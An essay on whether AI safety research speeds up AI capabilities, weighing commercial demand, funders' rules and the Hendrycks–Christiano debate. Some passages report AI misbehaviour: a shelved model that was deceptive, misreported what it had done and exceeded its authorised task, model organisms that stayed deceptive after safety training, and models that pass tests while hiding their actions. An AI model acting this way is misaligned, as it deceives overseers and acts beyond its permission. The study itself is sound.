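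Fairness shows that an area can attract a lot of research without much demand from companies. Critch forecast that fairness's neglect score would fall from 7 in 2015 to 2 in 2030, mostly because researchers were excited about it. Silva counts 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, yet Strauss and colleagues found that by early 2025 only academics were still paying attention to ethics and bias in generative AI.

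Comparing companies with universities better shows what companies want. The six universities that Strauss and colleagues studied published more than twice as many papers on generative AI as the five companies. After adjusting for shared authorship, the universities had 28 papers on accuracy problems, such as made-up facts and coding errors, and the companies had 24. The universities had 53 papers on misinformation, and the companies had 8. Customers will pay for fewer coding errors, but they have less reason to pay for research on how other people might use a model to spread falsehoods. The counts are small and come from keyword searches, so only large differences are informative.

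Commercial demand can also be strong in areas with few published papers. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, although companies rely on filters to sell their models. Staffing and budgets would be a better measure of demand, but companies rarely break them down by research area. One of the few public clues is that Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5.

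### Demand and spillover in four cases

The table compares commercial demand with knowledge spillover. These cases illustrate the four combinations but do not show how common each one is.

| | Little knowledge spillover | Real knowledge spillover |
|---|---|---|
| High demand | Jailbreak classifiers | Preference learning |
| Low demand | Model organisms of misalignment | Early research on induction heads |

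Commercial demand is a good guide to the spillovers from preference learning. Delaney and colleagues consider more helpful AI systems the largest benefit of preference learning to companies, and other developers reused both RLHF and AI feedback. Christiano thinks other people would soon have adopted RLHF, which also fits the second inference.

Jailbreak classifiers are in high demand because Anthropic would not sell its best model to everyone without them, but they leave the main model unchanged. Unlearning, which removes dangerous or private knowledge from a model, is a less clear example of safety work with high demand and little effect on capabilities. One method reduced a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity almost to the level of guessing, with little loss on ordinary tests. Delaney and colleagues do not expect unlearning to make models more useful,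 except by making them safe enough to deploy more widely. Companies may still want it because European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, and unlearning could spare a company from retraining its model each time someone uses that right. More than 1,000 teams entered a Google DeepMind competition for new unlearning methods.

Model organisms of misalignment are relatively simple AI systems that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour and test remedies. In the only company paper that Delaney and colleagues put in this category, models trained to deceive generally remained deceptive after safety training. Companies have reasons to avoid such work, since it may alarm the public, encourage regulation, or make it easier for a court to find them negligent because they knew about a danger. Anthropic pioneered the research anyway. Silva counts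 only three conference papers up to 2025 that are mainly about model organisms, so each new one probably has a larger counterfactual impact than another paper on preference learning.

No customer asked Anthropic to study induction heads, yet the results helped H3's designers, though they had a close substitute in the associative recall task. Safety researchers who wanted to know how models learn from their prompts may have had to wait much longer for an equally good explanation. The same work can therefore bring its safety benefit forward by $L_s$ years and its harm by $L_c$ years, and the net benefit becomes

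$$L_s b - L_c h.$$

If $b=1$ and $h=2$, a year of the capability use does twice as much harm as a year of the safety use does good. With $L_s$ at three years and $L_c$ at six months, the work still has a net benefit of $3 - 1 = 2$. Demand for a product mostly affects $L_c$, and $L_s$ can stay long if companies want only the capability use.

### What OpenAI's shelved model adds

Critch expected companies to pay for systems that understood what customers wanted. Customers who hand long tasks to an agent also need it to stay within its instructions and report truthfully what it did. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.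 It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task became hard. But it also tried to use outside tools even when doing so could create safety risks. A more persistent agent is more useful to customers, provided that it stops when it should.

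OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a bad time for sales. Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day, and OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. The amount of revenue OpenAI lost is unknown, but it was less than the new model's total sales would have been, because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a new model would raise a hypothetical company's revenue of $40 billion a year by 2 per cent, and an alignment failure delays it by three months. The delay costs the company $200 million in revenue, which is a strong incentive to pay for a method that would have prevented it.

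OpenAI faced legal and political pressure as well as the risk of lost sales. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was also about to hold a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Shelving the model is therefore good evidence that alignment failures can cost revenue, but weaker evidence of what customers alone would have demanded.

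If such failures now cost revenue, honesty and respect for limits are in high demand. Delaney and colleagues predicted in 2024 that companies would do more work on honesty, because it would make their systems more useful, and on power-seeking if models became capable enough to show it. OpenAI plans to train GPT-6.1 Astra's base model further for later versions of GPT-6, so it has a strong reason to look for a fix itself. An outside researcher who found the same fix might make it available only slightly sooner.

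A fix could have a large deployment effect, because it might have let OpenAI launch in October. But it might not teach other developers much about building more capable models. Asking before using a tool does not make an agent better at the task, and Hendrycks expected training against power-seeking to reduce general capabilities. For this kind of work, demand is a better guide to the deployment effect than to the knowledge spillover.

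Demand also depends on whether anyone notices the failure. OpenAI reacted to behaviour that its tests had found. If a training method had taught the model to pass those tests while hiding its actions, the model might well have been on sale in October. Companies have a clear commercial reason to fix deception that they or their customers notice, but a weaker one to search for deception that neither notices. Research on undetected deception could therefore still have a large counterfactual impact, even though companies now pay to make models honest.

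### When demand misleads

Regulation can create demand for safety work that does not improve a product. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires safety evaluations of some general-purpose models, so the fact that a company pays for them is not evidence that they make its models more capable. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. An independent researcher who builds a demanding test may therefore add a lot even where companies already spend heavily.

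The prospect of regulation can also discourage research. According to Delaney and colleagues, companies may worry that progress in interpretability will lead sooner to burdensome rules that depend on it. Critch sees an opportunity for researchers in this link. Companies can more easily argue that a requirement is impossible if the techniques needed to meet it are ten years away. Researchers who develop those techniques early make it easier for a government to impose the requirement, and companies then need techniques they did not want before.

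Reputation is another reason for companies to support work that customers barely notice. Delaney and colleagues think impressive interpretability research helps a company recruit technical staff. Concern for reputation can also make companies avoid useful research that would embarrass them, such as work on model organisms.

Demand is least reliable as a guide to research whose uses appear late. In 2017, RLHF was used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which few customers would have paid for. Anyone judging RLHF by demand then would probably have expected small spillovers, but five years later it was part of ChatGPT. Delaney and colleagues considered debate between AI systems too undeveloped in 2024 to help with products, but we can infer little from that about its eventual uses.

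Once a use becomes obvious, competitors look for substitutes, which limits how much time the early research saved them. Christiano's argument about RLHF depends on this, but it is weaker if the early research made the use obvious. Without InstructGPT's results, other companies might have taken longer to realise that preference learning was worth paying for.

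## What rules do researchers and funders follow, and are they sound?

A grant application rarely shows how much a project would advance capabilities or how soon a company would have done the same work, so researchers and funders who worry about advancing capabilities rely on simpler rules. The best known is the minimal-externality rule, Hendrycks's advice to choose safety research that leaves general capabilities almost unchanged. Other rules are to measure capabilities before and after applying a method, to avoid building larger models just to study them, and to keep risky findings private.

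### The case for a simple rule

Hendrycks agrees that the real aim is to improve the balance between safety and capabilities. He would still steer researchers away from a project that adds a lot of safety and a little capability, even though it would improve that balance. He borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between what makes an action right and how people should decide what to do. Drivers want to avoid hurting anyone, for example, but they do better with a fixed rule against driving after drinking than by judging their own fitness to drive each evening.

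Hendrycks thinks AI researchers are in a similar position. They are uncertain about the effects of their work, companies have strong incentives to make models superhuman, and competition pushes everyone to move faster. These conditions make motivated reasoning easy, because a researcher whose employer wants a better model can readily believe that improving it is safety work. Hendrycks wants a goal that many researchers can follow and measure. He acknowledges that he may be particularly risk-averse and that people will not always meet the standard.

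The set of projects that pass can change with the evidence. If work on adversarial robustness became the best way to raise accuracy on ImageNet, Hendrycks would expect many capability researchers to take it up, and he would want safety researchers to move to something else. He does not want anyone to make models worse on purpose, since developers would be less likely to use the result.

### Measuring, and working at current scale

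The before-and-after test lets other people check whether a project has followed the rule. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that cautious researchers report when a method has almost no effect on general capabilities, but they set no threshold. A small test can also hide a gain. Suppose a model answers about 70 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly before and after treatment. If the two results were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference would be

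$$1.96\sqrt{2\times\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{1000}}\approx 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points in either direction. A researcher could honestly report no significant change when the method had added 3 points. Asking the same questions both times usually narrows the margin, and so does a longer test.

The advice to work at current scale is a response to a common argument from AI companies, that safety researchers need the most capable models because some problems appear only in them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require better models, and that safety researchers can wait and use the results of the many other people already improving capabilities. Some teams also argue that they should race ahead of their competitors because they have the purest motives. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt any team could reliably keep a large lead, and think the resources might do more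 good in safety research even if one could.

Safety research will still be needed as models improve. Hendrycks and a co-author extrapolated the trend between image classifiers' accuracy and their skill at anomaly detection. They measured this skill as the chance that a detector gives a higher warning score to a random unfamiliar image than to a random familiar one. If the trend held, even a classifier with perfect accuracy would score only about 88 per cent, so researchers would still have to improve detection directly.

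Christiano rejects the minimal-externality rule but has much more sympathy for this one. A team that builds a bigger model is trying to advance capabilities, so it will probably advance them more than a team that does so by accident. And much of the apparent value of studying the bigger model early comes from easy discoveries that researchers could make just as well later. By contrast, researchers who avoided every method with an externality would never make the easy discoveries in many areas. Christiano calls this his best guess and says the question is far from settled.

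His own experience supports him, since most of the work he hoped to build on RLHF did not succeed with GPT-3 and had to wait for better models. Outside researchers also have a shorter wait than they once did, because the best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. The rule is harder to apply inside a leading laboratory, which will build its next model whether or not the safety team asks for it.

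### Keeping research private

MIRI adopted the best-known policy of secrecy in 2018. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that most of its new results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. He worried that a better basic understanding of AI could also help people build it. He also wanted MIRI's researchers to follow their ideas without stopping to ask whether each one was safe to publish.

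Two years later, MIRI reported that its private research had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. We can't tell whether secrecy prevented any harm, because others might not have found much to use in the failed research. Secrecy did make it harder for outsiders to correct the work or learn from its failure.

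Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published a more detailed policy in 2022. It classed information as secret (for named individuals), private (for a fixed group) or public. Under this policy, the company's researchers still published early results on sparse autoencoders in December 2022. Sparse autoencoders separate the concepts that a network mixes together in its internal signals, and they became one of the most widely used methods in interpretability. In 2023 Conjecture shifted its attention to designing AI systems that reason in ways people can follow, and some of the researchers behind the autoencoder work left. The company does not appear to have published an assessment of how well the policy worked.

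A company can also withhold only what it considers capabilities research. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up progress. This policy depends on labelling research correctly. Anthropic had published Constitutional AI as safety research three months earlier, and Google's researchers later showed that AI feedback could also replace human labels for helpfulness. A policy based on the likely uses of research would do better than one based only on its purpose, although Anthropic might reasonably have published the method under either.

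### What funders require

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Hendrycks directs, sets the strictest criterion. Its *Compute Cluster* describes its offer to researchers of free use of 256 powerful graphics chips. CAIS must approve each project in advance, and researchers can lose access if they use the chips for anything outside the approved research directions. CAIS excludes projects that improve general capabilities, including those that improve safety only by doing so. Read literally, this rule would exclude OpenAI's work on process supervision, which made a system better at mathematics.

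The US National Science Foundation used a weaker test in a $20 million programme on safe AI that it announced in 2023. It excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly by improving ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks. Some people read this as a ban on research that greatly advances capabilities as a side effect. But one reader pointed out that a proposal for a tool for understanding models would pass even if the tool turned out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety, because its safety benefit would not come from improving those measures.

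The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, wants projects to advance cooperative abilities more than they advance those also useful for deception or coercion. For example, the ability to make binding promises also lets an agent make binding threats. The foundation is particularly likely to fund measurements that separate good uses from bad ones, and it has funded a project at Uppsala University on measuring AI systems' ability to coerce. Its criterion resembles Hendrycks's aim of improving the balance, but it concerns harmful uses more than the speed of AI development.

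The foundation has also said that it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results, because such research can usually find money elsewhere. It took a similar approach in a $10 million call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and two other funders, announced in June (Hammond, 2026, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). Reviewers for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* consider whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem a project addresses. None of the listed criteria mentions capability spillovers, though individual funders may add their own conditions. The commercial criterion would count against some projects with large spillovers, since research in commercial demand often has them. But the call also covers infrastructure that lets agents deal with one another safely,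 which could make those agents easier to deploy.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is among the largest funders of AI safety research. It offered about $40 million for technical work in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025). Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas it wanted to fund, sets no limit on how much the work may advance capabilities. In one area, the guide asks researchers to go further than companies already have reason to in making models reason in readable text. In another, it welcomes methods for getting the best possible performance from a model, and notes that a strong method could improve the model's capabilities after training.

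The guide focuses more on the risk that safety methods might make models worse. Applicants who propose more transparent architectures get extra credit for analysing how much harder it would be to match leading models. For new approaches to aligning superintelligence, the funder prefers methods that have some chance of using computing power as efficiently as current ones. This makes sense if the aim is for developers to adopt the methods, but it is in tension with the minimal-externality rule. A method that doesn't reduce performance is more likely to be adopted, and also more likely to help a product.

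Grantmakers may consider externalities without mentioning them in a call for proposals. Ajeya Cotra considered them when she asked people in the field about funding better measurements of AI. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists "project risks" among the evaluation criteria, which could include the risk of drawing more money into AI. On the technical side, MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page for applicants to a research training programme, describes assessing possible grants by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Neglectedness favours work that companies would not soon do anyway, but none of the three criteria directly measures the effect on capabilities.

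No funder appears to have published a case in which it refused a grant because the research might advance AI capabilities. This does not show that such refusals are rare. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, which makes many small grants for AI safety, describes the grants it makes but usually not the applications it rejects.

### Christiano's case against the rule

Christiano thinks the debate should be about quantities. He would value a project roughly as

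$$s-Xa,$$

where $s$ is its safety progress, $a$ is how much it speeds up AI, and $X$ is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of speedup. He counts one unit of safety and one unit of capability as amounts that take similar labour to discover.

If one unit of capability does as much harm as $X$ units of safety do good, a project that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability is worth $10-X$. A project that produces 1 unit of safety and no capability is worth 1, so the first project is better whenever $X$ is below 9. Someone who followed the minimal-externality rule would choose the second whatever the value of $X$. Christiano had seen no reasonable rough calculation that justified so much emphasis on externalities. He is generally wary of letting ends justify means, but thinks most good arguments for firm moral rules do not apply here.

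Hendrycks's worry about motivated reasoning somewhat weakens this example. Suppose the researcher was too hopeful, and the first project actually produces 3 units of safety and 2 of capability. It is then better only if $3-2X$ is more than 1, so correcting for a fairly ordinary amount of wishful thinking lowers the threshold for $X$ from 9 to 1.

But a researcher who fools himself about these numbers can do the same about whether an externality is minimal. A funder could correct for the bias without banning the project, for instance by halving the claimed safety benefit and doubling the claimed speedup. The first project would then score $5-2X$ and still be better for any $X$ below 2. Unlike the rule, this correction keeps the most valuable projects eligible for funding.

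### How much acceleration is at stake?

Christiano also estimates that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities, overall progress would speed up by less than 1 per cent. He starts from his guess that 10 per cent more capability researchers would speed up progress by only about 3 per cent, and he expects a smaller effect from safety researchers because they are not trying to speed it up.

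If AI capabilities advanced 1 per cent faster, a level of capability otherwise ten years away would arrive about five weeks sooner. All safety researchers would have about 1 per cent less time before any given level of capability, so at an unchanged rate of work they would make about 1 per cent less progress by then. A rule that prevented the whole speedup would therefore be worth following only if it reduced safety progress by less than 1 per cent. A strict rule would probably reduce it by more, because it would rule out much of the work on human feedback and oversight, and researchers would not always find an equally good substitute.

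This calculation includes only the value of extra time for research. If people would also use the five weeks to agree on regulation, then $X$ is higher and the rule looks better. On the other hand, safety research is much less than a tenth of the field, at roughly 2 per cent of AI articles by ETO's count. If the effect shrinks in proportion, the speedup is less than 0.2 per cent, or about a week in ten years.

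Christiano calls the estimate a rough argument that people should check against the facts, and RLHF, the best-known case, could contradict it. Habryka's guesses imply that RLHF alone brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks through ChatGPT. If so, one line of research would account for most or all of the estimate's five weeks. Christiano thinks his own early work brought AGI forward by a few days, which is well within his estimate. Accepting the 1 per cent figure therefore means agreeing with him about RLHF.

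### Are safety researchers' ideas unusually influential?

One participant in Christiano's exchange with Hendrycks objected that averages don't show where the best ideas come from. The participant argued that people who worry about AI safety are unusually good at imagining AGI and unusually interested in designs beyond making networks bigger. The participant considered RLHF a prime example of the ideas this group produces and expected others to come from interpretability research.

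Christiano agrees that safety researchers have many interesting ideas but thinks most are irrelevant to progress. Capability researchers have plenty of ideas too. In his view, one of the field's most persistent mistakes is to overvalue clever ideas compared with spending more on scale. He describes RLHF itself as an example of the simple approach of making the network bigger and training it directly on what developers care about.

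Hendrycks's *Pragmatic AI Safety* series gives more credit to ideas. In one of its examples, an early Transformer for images treated each image as a long string of pixels and needed too much computing power. Google researchers then divided images into small patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 pieces instead of 50,176. Because attention compares every piece with every other, this saved far more computing power than a modest increase in spending could have bought.

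The example shows that a single idea can matter a great deal, but it came from capability researchers. There are fewer examples from safety researchers. RLHF had a large effect on products, while work on induction heads made a small and replaceable contribution to H3. RLHF alone is enough to make the average effect of safety research a poor guide to the worst case. It doesn't justify restricting every project, especially since the participant who raised the objection was not very worried about safety researchers working on their own ideas. He worried more about people who try to win prestige at leading laboratories by making a transformative idea work, and people who urge the whole field to try more varied approaches.

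### When AI systems do part of the research

Christiano made his estimate in 2023, when people did nearly all AI research. AI agents can now propose, test and revise training methods, which affects his assumptions in different ways.

His view that safety researchers' ideas are not especially scarce looks stronger for problems where solutions can be clearly scored. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. If the same holds for capabilities, a laboratory that never saw a particular safety paper could often find a substitute quickly. This evidence does not cover new ways of framing a problem, where human ideas may still matter more.

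Reusing a published method has also become easier. An engineer once had to read a paper, rewrite its code and decide whether it was worth a training run, but an agent can try the methods from many papers in a weekend. Safety results may therefore spread into capability research faster than they did in 2023, though the gain from each result should be shorter-lived if competitors find substitutes just as fast.

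The largest change is to a route to faster progress that Christiano's estimate leaves out. He considered how much safety researchers' own work would add to progress, but some of them now develop controls that let a laboratory trust its research agents. To use invented figures, suppose those agents would speed up a laboratory's research by 20 per cent, and better controls let it start using them three months earlier. By the formula used for Constitutional AI, the laboratory's later progress would come about two weeks sooner. Hendrycks's rule would not catch this, because the controls leave the model's general capabilities unchanged.

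That is a weak reason to avoid research on controls. Withholding controls would delay only laboratories that refuse to run their agents without them, while less careful laboratories would run the same agents with less protection.
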